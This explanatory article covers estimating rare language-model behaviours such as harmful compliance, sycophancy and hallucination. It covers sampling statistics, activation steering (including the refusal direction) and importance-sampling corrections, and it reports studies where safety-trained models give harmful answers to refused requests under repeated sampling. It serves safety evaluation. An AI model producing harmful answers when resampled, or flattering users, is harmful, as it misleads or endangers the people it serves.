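# Estimating rare behaviours in language models from biased samples

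## What is a rare behaviour, and why does ordinary sampling miss it?

Rare-event estimation for language models means measuring how often a model produces a specified kind of output that is too infrequent to count directly. A language model is a program that continues a text, and a chatbot is a language model that continues a user's question with an answer. Most chatbots draw each piece of the answer at random from a list of weighted options, so the same question asked twice usually gets two different answers. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply once in ten thousand tries, or once in a billion. Such low rates matter because a safety test might cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries every day, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*.

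Physicists and engineers have long had the same difficulty with rare failures of physical systems. One standard remedy is to simulate a distorted version of the system in which the failure happens often, then correct the count for the distortion. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups applied this idea to language models, in some cases by altering a model's internal workings until unwanted outputs became common. The hard part is knowing how far to trust the corrected count. This section first explains what is being estimated and how much sampling it takes to measure it directly, by querying the model repeatedly and counting how often the behaviour appears.

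### Outputs as a probability distribution

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a query $x$ and the prefix generated so far, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. A complete output $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ therefore has a definite probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

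$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) starts from this product and treats a language model as physicists treat any random process that unfolds in time, with each output as one trajectory. The product is easy to compute for a single output, but there are far too many outputs to list. GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of only ten tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

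The rule for picking the next token is the decoding rule, and it changes the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so (small numerical quirks aside) the same query gets the same answer every time. Sampling draws the token at random, usually with a setting called temperature. If $z_v$ is the raw score that the model computes for token $v$, then at temperature $\tau$ the token has probability

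$$p_\tau(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likely tokens, higher ones spread it more evenly, and greedy decoding is the limit at temperature 0.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the answer to a dangerous request can open with only two tokens. At temperature 1, the token that begins a refusal has probability 0.999 and the token that begins a compliant answer has probability 0.001. Greedy decoding always gives the refusal. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a compliant opening about once in a thousand answers, and if half of those answers are harmful, harmful answers have a frequency of 0.0005. The probability of a compliant opening falls to about one in a million at temperature 0.5 and rises to about three in a hundred at temperature 2. Many systems also apply a cut-off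 called top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach, say, 90% of the probability. In this example, the cut-off removes the compliant opening, which reduces the frequency of harmful answers to zero.

So a frequency belongs to a model together with its decoding settings. The term *target model* covers both.

Many safety evaluations use greedy decoding because, as *Leak@k* (2025), a paper on unlearning (training meant to make a model forget particular information), explains, greedy answers are deterministic and reproducible. But a greedy answer is only one of the many answers the model could give, so for a fixed query a greedy test can only report 0% or 100%, whatever the true frequency. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes prompts for which between 1% and 10% of sampled answers are harmful but the greedy evaluation reports no risk. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning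 and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compared the greedy answer to one query with 1,024 sampled answers and found that the sampled answers were more toxic on average for every model tested.

### Events, judges and query risk

An *event* is the set of outputs that count as showing the behaviour. Some events have a precise numerical definition. Dorman and colleagues measured how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, as defined by a standard readability index. Events in safety work rarely have such a definition. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that issues a combination of commands that deletes important data. The agent either does this or doesn't, with no natural scale in between. In practice a *judge*, usually another trained model, reads each output and decides whether it belongs to the event.

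Write $h(y;x)=1$ if the judge places output $y$ to query $x$ in the event, and $0$ otherwise. The *query risk* is then

$$Q(x)=\Pr_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(y;x)=1\big]=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,h(y;x).$$

The name comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) called the same quantity the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that many queries have non-zero values below 0.01, including queries that the model refuses nearly every time.

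The sum in this formula runs over an enormous number of outputs. A single harmful answer of several hundred tokens may have a probability far below $10^{-50}$, because that probability is the product of several hundred token probabilities. The query risk may still be $10^{-4}$, because a harmful answer can be worded in so many ways. Finding one harmful answer and computing its probability therefore gives almost no information about the query risk.

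A behaviour can also be rare because few queries trigger it. Let $D$ be the distribution of queries that users send. The overall frequency of the behaviour is the average of $Q(x)$ over $D$. This average could be one in a million because every query carries that risk, in which case the rarity is in the output and repeating any query often enough will eventually produce the behaviour. It could also be one in a million because one query in a million always produces the behaviour and the rest never do. The rarity is then in the input, and repeating a query only helps if it is one that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the pure input case, with random inputs to models run at temperature 0. Real deployments presumably involve both kinds of rarity. Query risk measures only the output kind, because it holds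 the query fixed.

### From a small probability to a daily count

If $n$ queries each have risk $p$ and the answers are independent, the expected number of events is $np$, and the chance of at least one event is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour has probability $p=10^{-6}$ per query, the expected number of occurrences in a million queries is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. These figures are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one occurrence, $1-(1-p)^n$, as $np$ for this case, which would make an occurrence certain. The approximation is good only when $np$ is well below 1. At a million queries a day, the behaviour would occur once a day on average, but more than a third of days would have no occurrences.

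Models in actual use handle larger volumes of messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If every message carried a risk of $10^{-6}$, there would be about 2,500 events a day on average. At $10^{-9}$ there would be two or three, with about a 92% chance of at least one on any given day.

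Messages differ in risk, and most have nothing to do with the behaviour. For queries with risks $p_1,\dots,p_n$, Jones and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one event as $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, and the expected number of events is the sum of the $p_i$. A hundred queries at a risk of 0.01 add as much to that sum as a billion queries at $10^{-9}$. A tester who tries a query of either kind once or twice will probably not see the behaviour.

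### What plain sampling costs

*Plain sampling*, also called naive Monte Carlo, is the obvious way to estimate a query risk $p$. Draw $N$ independent answers from the target model, let the judge count the $k$ that belong to the event, and report $\hat p=k/N$. The estimate is right on average for any $N$. Its variance is $p(1-p)/N$, so its standard error as a fraction of the true value is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

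If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ per sample, $N$ samples contain $Np$ hits on average. When $p$ is small, the relative error of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on this expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 hits, so $N \approx 100/p$ samples.

| True query risk | Samples for one expected hit | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit | Samples for 10% relative error |
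|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 100 | about 300 | about $10^4$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^4$ | about $3\times10^4$ | about $10^6$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^6$ | about $3\times10^6$ | about $10^8$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^9$ | about $3\times10^9$ | about $10^{11}$ |

A computing cluster that generated and judged a thousand answers a second would need more than three years to collect, for a single query, the number of samples in the bottom right-hand cell. People often use fewer samples. Liu and colleagues say that an event with probability near $10^{-5}$ requires about a million, which yields ten hits and a relative error of about 32%. That is accurate enough to estimate the order of magnitude, but not to tell whether a new version of the model is 20% safer than the old one.

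The standard error also doesn't show how skewed the estimates are when hits are scarce. Suppose $p=10^{-5}$ and $N=10{,}000$. About 90% of such experiments produce no hits, so the estimate is zero. About 9% produce exactly one, so the estimate is $10^{-4}$, ten times the true value. No possible estimate is close to $p$, although the average over many repetitions is correct. As Wu and Hilton note, once $p$ is far below $1/N$ the estimate is almost always zero, so the experiment cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

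A sample with no hits still puts an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk is $p$, then $N$ answers all miss the event with probability $(1-p)^N\approx e^{-Np}$, which falls to 5% when $Np=\ln 20\approx 3$. So $N$ answers without a hit rule out, at 95% confidence, any risk above about $3/N$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at each end, so it uses 3.7 instead of 3.) Ten thousand answers without a hit bound the query risk below $3\times10^{-4}$, but a risk just under that bound would still produce about 300 events in a million repetitions of the query. Lowering the bound to $10^{-9}$ would require three billion answers without a hit.

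A few hits give a better estimate of $p$ than none, but still an imprecise one. The exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains every value of $p$ for which the observed count is neither implausibly high nor implausibly low. One hit in 10,000 gives an interval from about $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5.6\times10^{-4}$, a factor of more than 200. Ten hits in 10,000 give about $4.8\times10^{-4}$ to $1.8\times10^{-3}$, a factor of nearly four. Angell and colleagues quote this second interval in a footnote, but give the upper end as $1.8\times10^{-4}$, which must be a misprint because it is below the lower end. The footnote still shows that counts from 10,000 answers, which they used to check a faster method, are themselves noisy for the rarest events.

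### Ten thousand answers to the same request

The same paper contains the most direct demonstration of how much a single answer per query can miss. Angell and colleagues took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and gave them to five openly available, safety-trained models without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round refusals). Each model gave one greedy answer per request, then 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. The benchmark's judge model scored every answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

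| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the greedy test, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to five of 313 requests, and Olmo-3-7B to just one. After 10,000 samples, the share of requests with a harmful answer had grown about sixfold for Llama-3.2-1B, which had done badly from the start, and about sixtyfold for Olmo-3-7B. The second test differs from the first in two ways, since it uses sampling instead of greedy decoding and also allows 10,000 tries. The number of tries clearly explains much of the increase, because the number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising for every model as the samples accumulated.

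The 74.0% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the rate at which answers were harmful. A request with a query risk of $10^{-4}$ has about a 63% chance of being counted, and one with a risk of $10^{-5}$ has less than a 10% chance. The right-hand column is therefore roughly the share of requests whose query risk is above $10^{-4}$. By the rule of three, each of the remaining 26% for Llama-3.1-8B probably has a risk below $3\times10^{-4}$, but the experiment doesn't show that they are safe.

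Some of the flagged answers may also be the judge's mistakes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests from an older Llama model, and found a harmful answer for 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests depending on which judge they used. These are also fairly small models, well behind the current frontier, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the largest systems.

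The ranking of the models is perhaps the more useful result. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the greedy test. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but by 1,000 samples the order has reversed, and at 10,000 the gap is ten percentage points. (The paper's text has "Llama-3.2-8B" at this point, a slip for Llama-3.1-8B.)

The ranking of two models can reverse as more answers are sampled, even if neither model changes. For example, model A might have a query risk of 0.1 on 5% of requests and zero on the others, while model B has a query risk of 0.001 on 80% of requests and zero on the others. One sampled answer per request would catch A failing on 0.5% of requests and B on 0.08%, so A looks about six times worse. After 10,000 samples per request, A has failed on 5% of requests and B on 80%. Which model is safer depends on whether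 the concern is the average answer or a user who keeps resampling the same request, and a test with one answer per request cannot address the second concern. The two models differ in how query risks are spread across requests, and recovering that spread requires estimating the small risks one by one.

With plain sampling, the experiment needed more than 15 million answers to resolve risks down to about one in ten thousand. The same design would need about 1.6 trillion answers to resolve risks of one in a billion.

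## How does steering a model produce rare behaviours, and how are the samples biased?

Activation steering makes a behaviour more common by changing the numbers a language model computes as it runs, while leaving the query and the stored weights the same. Suppose a model flatters its user once in ten thousand answers. Plain sampling would need about a million answers to measure that rate to within 10%. A steered model might flatter in a third of its answers, so a few hundred answers would contain plenty of examples. But these examples come from a different distribution, so counting them estimates the steered model's rate rather than the original model's.

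### Building a steering vector

As it processes text, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer in turn reads the list and adds to its values. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into raw scores used to sample the next token. Many researchers think that broad traits of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space. If so, moving the activations along a trait's direction should strengthen that trait.

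*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced persona vectors, which are one way to find such directions. Its traits include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). One of the hallucination questions is about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, in *Steering at the Source* (2026), and Angell and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

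1. Write five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait and the other doesn't. Combine them with 20 questions that invite the trait, which gives 200 prompts.
2. Sample answers and have a judge score each from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Angell and colleagues keep trait-prompted answers that score at least 50 on the trait and ordinary answers that score below 50, and drop any answer with coherence below 50.
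3. Run each remaining answer through the model, record the activations at some layer $\ell$, and average them over the answer's tokens. Call the result $\bar h^{(\ell)}(y)$.
4. Average these over the set with the trait, $S_+$, and the set without it, $S_-$, and subtract:

$$v^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{|S_+|}\sum_{y\in S_+}\bar h^{(\ell)}(y)-\frac{1}{|S_-|}\sum_{y\in S_-}\bar h^{(\ell)}(y).$$

5. Take the system prompts away, ask the query of interest, and at each token replace the activations $h^{(\ell)}$ with $h^{(\ell)}+\lambda v^{(\ell)}$, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength.

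Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so subtracting their means cancels most of what they have in common, such as topic and grammar. The result contains the trait, along with any accidental difference between the sets. If the sycophantic answers happened to be chattier, steering would make the model chattier too.

Steering is a few years older than persona vectors. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) trace it to 2023 work by Turner and colleagues, who used a single pair of contrasting prompts, and to later work that averaged over many pairs. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that a single direction largely governs whether a chat model refuses a request. Angell and colleagues used that refusal direction to sample harmful answers, and persona vectors to sample sycophancy and hallucination.

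### How the vector changes the odds

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the activations turn into token scores by a single linear map. Adding $\lambda v$ to the activations then adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the query. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ in contexts with the trait, minus its average in contexts without it. If the simplified model has learned its training data perfectly, their definitions imply that the steered probability of $z$ in context $c$ is

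$$p_\lambda(z\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\lambda M(z)}}{\sum_u p(u\mid c)\,e^{\lambda M(u)}}.$$

Suppose a user asks whether their poem is good, and the model can open its answer with "Partly", "Yes" or "Absolutely". These have $M$ values of 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength $\lambda$ | "Partly" | "Yes" | "Absolutely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
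| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average. The probability of "Yes" therefore rises until the strength reaches about 2.2, then falls as "Absolutely" becomes more probable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall like this, and that only those with the highest $M$ keep rising. They saw the same pattern in real models, where extreme steering towards sycophancy left words such as "brilliant", "superior" and "absolutely" among the most probable next tokens.

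In a real model, later layers process the altered activations in complicated ways, so the formula is only a guide. But as the steering strength grows, the added vector dominates the activations until the token scores no longer depend on the query.

### What rises and what breaks as strength increases

Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had a judge mark whether the concept was present. Its frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve. They also measured how well the steered models predicted a million tokens of ordinary web text. Prediction got worse as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, and for small strengths the damage grew roughly with the square of the strength. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter, which suggests that mild steering does little harm to prediction.

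*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) steered three open models towards sycophancy on 20 prompts, and repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same size. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Sycophancy, unsteered | Sycophancy, steered | Sycophancy, random vectors | Coherence, unsteered to steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 23.0 | 49.5 | 27.0 | 91.5 to 89.5 |
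| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | 34.5 | 23.7 | 92.5 to 93.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | 48.5 | 22.5 | 91.8 to 89.0 |

The two large increases have standard errors of about 7 points, so they are clear but imprecise. Random vectors had much smaller effects, which is good evidence that the direction matters and that the increases don't come just from disturbing the model. The layer also matters. In SmolLM3-3B, the best strength at layer 15 raised sycophancy by 26.5 points, while no positive strength at layer 12 raised it. These are average scores, so a doubled score doesn't mean that sycophantic answers became twice as frequent.

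The steered answers in this experiment remained coherent because the strengths were modest (at most 3 in the paper's units). Papers scale their vectors differently, so their strengths aren't comparable. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used coefficients as large as 500, at which some of its results were hard to distinguish from model collapse. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and four at strength 5.

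Past some point, more steering can make the trait less visible. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. The fall in trait scores doesn't match the S-shaped curve, probably because a judge can't credit a trait to incoherent text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw some departures from their own curve where punctuation marks displaced the concept's words.

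Standard ability tests give little warning of this collapse. Izawa and colleagues steered two models towards six personas. Except for the hallucination persona, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.5%, even at strengths that made the models' written answers incoherent. Coherence also collapsed sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed one, and rare-event sampling needs amplification. Steering just three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, gave a better balance of trait and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons, but three of the four exceptions involved amplifying the safety-related traits in Llama-3.1-8B, including sycophancy and hallucination.

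### Other ways to make a behaviour common

Any method of eliciting a behaviour can supply samples, but reweighting them requires each output's probability under both the target model and the altered one. With steering, anyone who has the model's weights can compute both by running the finished text through the model once with the steering vector and once without it, then multiplying the token probabilities within each run. The run with the vector must use the same layer, strength and steered positions as during sampling.

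Prompting is simpler than steering. The tester adds an instruction, such as "agree with whatever the user believes", and the sample's probability is then $p(y\mid x')$, where $x'$ is the query with the instruction attached. Bas and Novak found that prompting did nearly as well as steering on misalignment traits, with an average score of 69.4 against 71.3. Averaged over all their trials, coherence was about 88 with prompting and 49.3 with steering. Steering can still be useful because a safety-trained model may refuse the instruction, or may obey it but mention it in its answer, which it would be unlikely to do without one. Steering strength can also be adjusted continuously, which is hard to do with a written instruction.

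Raising the temperature requires no vector or instruction, and the new probabilities can be computed from the same raw scores. Angell and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, who obtained harmful answers from chat models just by searching over decoding settings. However, a high temperature makes all unlikely tokens more likely, including those unrelated to the behaviour, so long answers tend to turn into nonsense.

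Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, produces a second language model with its own weights. Its output probabilities are as easy to compute as the target model's. Yang, Mittal and colleagues also build their sampling model by changing weights, which requires a training run.

The calculation fails when there is no definite sampling distribution. If a person spends an afternoon coaxing a harmful answer out of a chatbot, nobody can say how likely that exact text was. The calculation also fails when a commercial service hides its token probabilities.

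### Why raw counts from a steered model mislead

Suppose a query has two possible harmful answers. Answer A is a vague outline and answer B gives detailed instructions.

| | Probability under the target model | Probability under the steered model | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 250 times |
| Answer B | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 1,000 times |
| Either | 0.001 | 0.4 | 400 times |

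The obvious bias is that steered samples contain too many harmful answers. The harmful rate in the samples is 40%, while the query risk is 0.1%. Dividing the steered rate by 400 would correct this, but calculating that factor requires the query risk, which is the unknown. A factor from one query also can't safely be used for another, because steering may amplify their risks by different amounts. A query with a steered rate of 40% may be less risky than one with a steered rate of 20% if steering amplified the first far more.

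Raw counts also get the mix of harmful answers wrong. The steered samples are split evenly between A and B, but the target model gives A four times as often as B. Dividing both counts by 400 would correct the total but still give the same estimate, 0.0005, for each answer. Yang, Mittal and colleagues argue that a good sampling model should amplify all the event's outputs by similar factors. Steering tends not to do this, because it favours outputs that carry the trait most strongly. In the poem example, "Yes" is nine times as common as "Absolutely" without steering, but less than half as common at strength 3. A tester who reads steered samples to learn about a model's typical failures may therefore think those failures are more extreme than they are.

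Steering can also produce outputs that the target model would almost never write. Suppose the judge also counts a rambling answer C as harmful, and C has probability 0.1 under the steered model and $10^{-20}$ under the target model. The raw rate rises to 50%, but the true query risk is still 0.1%. A fifth of the harmful samples are now C, which no user is ever likely to see. A coherence filter may remove some answers like C, but a fluent answer can be just as improbable under the target model.

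One way to look for such outputs is to measure the perplexity of steered text under the unsteered model. For an output of $T$ tokens this is $p(y\mid x)^{-1/T}$, so higher perplexity means less probable text. In the sycophancy experiment in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the steered answers had a median perplexity 7% higher than the unsteered ones for SmolLM3-3B, 15% higher for Tülu 3 and 29% higher for OLMo 3. These differences compound over the length of an answer. At 200 tokens, a 7% increase makes the text about 750,000 times less probable, and a 29% increase about $10^{22}$ times. Part of this gap is expected because the experiment used greedy decoding, which makes the unsteered answers unusually probable. Random vectors also raised the perplexity for OLMo 3, by about 16%.

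Steered text can still be probable under the unsteered model. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) steered models to work better in particular languages and found that their answers remained nearly as probable. But low perplexity can be misleading, since text that repeats one word is very predictable. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes output such as "contentment contentment", which another language model scored as highly probable.

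A steered model can also give too little probability to text that the target model would write. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), one vector used to make a model fabricate less raised the perplexity of Wikipedia text from 4.81 without steering to 48 at strength 1 and 276 at strength 1.5. A model steered this strongly would rarely produce harmful answers in ordinary prose, even if the target model usually writes them that way. This under-coverage is hard to detect because the missing answers don't appear in the sample.

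### What a steered sample is evidence of

A harmful answer from a steered model is evidence that the model can produce the behaviour under that intervention. It may also be evidence about what the model knows. Bas and Novak found that steering was much worse than prompting at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), and suggest that steering is poor at supplying knowledge that isn't already active. If a steered model writes a working attack program, the knowledge was probably already in its weights.

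None of this shows how often the behaviour occurs without steering. Even saying that the unsteered model "could" give the same answer tells us almost nothing, because at temperature 1 with no cut-off, every token has some probability at every step, and so does every possible text. Similarly, Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out that finding a jailbreak doesn't establish how often the failure it produces occurs.

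The tester can compute the sampled answer's probability under the target model, which is a lower limit on the query risk. For example, if the tester finds answer B, the risk must be at least 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. Any single long answer is too improbable for this limit to help, so a useful estimate has to combine many samples and weight each one to correct for how much steering raised its probability.

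## When does reweighting biased samples give an unbiased estimate?

Importance sampling turns samples from a steered model into an estimate of the target model's query risk. It weights each harmful sample by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the steered model, so samples that steering made more probable count less. The estimate is right on average for any number of samples, provided that the steered model can produce every harmful output the target model can, and that the tester knows each sample's exact probability under both models.

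### The identity

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under the target model and $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal, both for the same query. The importance weight is $w(y)=p(y)/q(y)$. The average of weight times event indicator over the proposal's outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)\,h(y)\big]=\sum_{y:\,q(y)>0}q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)=\sum_{y:\,q(y)>0}p(y)\,h(y)=Q.$$

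The $q(y)$ cancels, which leaves a sum of target probabilities over event outputs. That sum equals the query risk $Q$ as long as it includes every event output that the target model can produce. A tester who draws $N$ outputs from the proposal therefore computes

$$\hat Q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(y_i)\,h(y_i).$$

Each term has mean $Q$, so the average does too. In the earlier example with two harmful answers, 1,000 steered samples would on average give the following.

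| | Target probability | Steered probability | Weight | Samples | Total added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 200 | 0.8 |
| Answer B | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 0.999 | 0.6 | 1.665 on average | 600 | 0 |

The sum is 1.0, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true risk of 0.001. Dividing the separate totals for A and B in the same way gives 0.0008 and 0.0002, so the weights also recover the correct proportions of the two harmful answers. The rambling answer C, which the target model almost never writes, would have a weight of $10^{-19}$, so a hundred samples of it would add practically nothing to the estimate.

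A real run won't contain exactly 200 of each answer. With 215 of A and 190 of B, the estimate is 0.00105. "Unbiased" means that such errors average out over many repetitions of the experiment. A single run can still be far off if the variance is high. The estimate also includes the judge's mistakes, because $Q$ is the rate at which the judge would flag the target model's outputs.

### The weight of a long answer

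Both models generate text token by token, so the weight is a product of next-token ratios, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues write it:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{q(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

If steering doubles the probability of each of five tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the weight is $1/32$. In practice, the tester adds up the log-probabilities under each model and subtracts the steered total from the original total, because the probability of a long answer is often too small to store as a standard 32-bit number.

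A token with the same probability under both models contributes a factor of 1 to an answer's weight. In some of their proposals, Angell and colleagues therefore steer only the opening tokens and then switch to the target model. The weight of such an answer depends only on its opening, even if the answer is hundreds of tokens long.

The product has to cover every token the model sampled, including those the judge never reads. A reasoning model, for example, writes intermediate steps before its answer. Angell and colleagues propose an extension to such models in which the judge sees only the answer, but the weight uses the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer. In their version for conversations, a simulated user replies to the model. The user's messages cancel out of the weight because the same simulator writes them in both cases, so each message has the same probability given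 the conversation so far.

### Every event output must be reachable

The identity requires $q(y)>0$ for every event output $y$ with $p(y)>0$. Angell and colleagues require the stronger condition that the proposal can produce every output the target model can. The weaker condition is enough for $\hat Q$ because harmless outputs contribute zero to it.

If the proposal can't produce some of the outputs that make up the event, the estimate converges to the probability of those it can produce, which is always an underestimate. A steered model that could never write answer A would give an estimate of 0.0002 instead of 0.001, however many samples the tester drew.

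Steering alone doesn't break this condition at an ordinary temperature, since every token keeps some probability, but cut-offs such as top-p do. Another common cut-off is top-k, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable tokens. In the poem example, the model steered at strength 5 opened with "Absolutely" 93.9% of the time, so a top-p setting of 0.9 would remove both other openings. The proposal would then never produce flattering answers that begin with "Yes", although the unsteered model begins 9% of its answers with that word.

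A cut-off on the target model doesn't bias the estimate if the tester gives the outputs it removes a weight of zero, since their target probability is zero. Applying the same cut-off to both models can bias the estimate, because steering changes which tokens the cut-off removes.

Mixing some of the target model into the proposal guarantees reachability. Angell and colleagues sample every token from a mixture that gives the target model weight $\alpha$, so the ratio of target to proposal probability for any next token is at most $1/\alpha$. But with $\alpha=0.1$, the bound on the weight of a ten-token answer is $10^{10}$, so the guarantee is of little use in practice. A proposal that gives an event output a tiny positive probability satisfies the condition but may still never produce that output in any feasible number of samples.

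### The probabilities must match the sampling

Both probabilities in the weight have to account for the decoding settings. In the earlier example, the model's compliant opening has probability 0.001 at temperature 1 and about one in a million at temperature 0.5. If the developer deploys the model at 0.5 but the tester computes $p$ at temperature 1, the first token alone makes the weight of every answer with that opening about 1,000 times too large.

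Cut-offs need the same care, since the software rescales the surviving tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the survivors hold 95% of the probability at each step, on average. Ignoring the rescaling makes each token's probability about 5% too low, and the probability of a 200-token answer too low by a factor of nearly 30,000. This error makes the estimate too high if it is in $q$ and too low if it is in $p$.

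The probability of an answer must also include the probability of the special end-of-text token that a model samples to stop. Without it, the product of the token probabilities is the chance that an output *begins* with this text. Suppose the target model would stop after a certain harmful answer with probability 0.9, while the steered model, which tends to write longer answers, would stop with probability 0.3. Leaving out the end-of-text token makes the weight three times too small. If the software cuts the answer off at a length limit, there is no such token to include.

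Li, Zhou and Lan list several of these problems in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They study reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers, but it needs the same probability ratios. They warn that sampling software may report probabilities that differ from those it used to draw the tokens, for instance when top-p is on. They also note that converting an answer to text and back can change its tokens. A word the model wrote as two tokens may come back as one, and the computed probability then belongs to a different output. Their remedy is to pass the original token IDs to the program that computes the probabilities.

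### Two programs can disagree about the same model

Two programs may compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights and settings. Many laboratories generate text with a fast program and compute probabilities afterwards with another. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the disagreement to different low-level routines and changes in that order, which can depend on how many answers the machine processes at once. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) also identifies differences in numerical precision as a cause, including the compressed storage that some fast programs use for earlier tokens.

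The gaps are usually small. *Relax* (2026) measured an average difference of 0.0122 in token log-probability for Qwen3-4B with the 16-bit number format BF16. The difference fell to 0.0016 with FP16, which stores numbers more precisely but over a narrower range. But the weight is a product over all the tokens, so these errors compound. Over 200 tokens, errors of 0.0122 in random directions would change a weight by roughly 20%, while errors all in the same direction would change it by a factor of about 11. With FP16, the corresponding figures are about 2% and 38%. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), the mismatch between whole-answer probabilities grew with length under BF16 and was about 24 times smaller under FP16.

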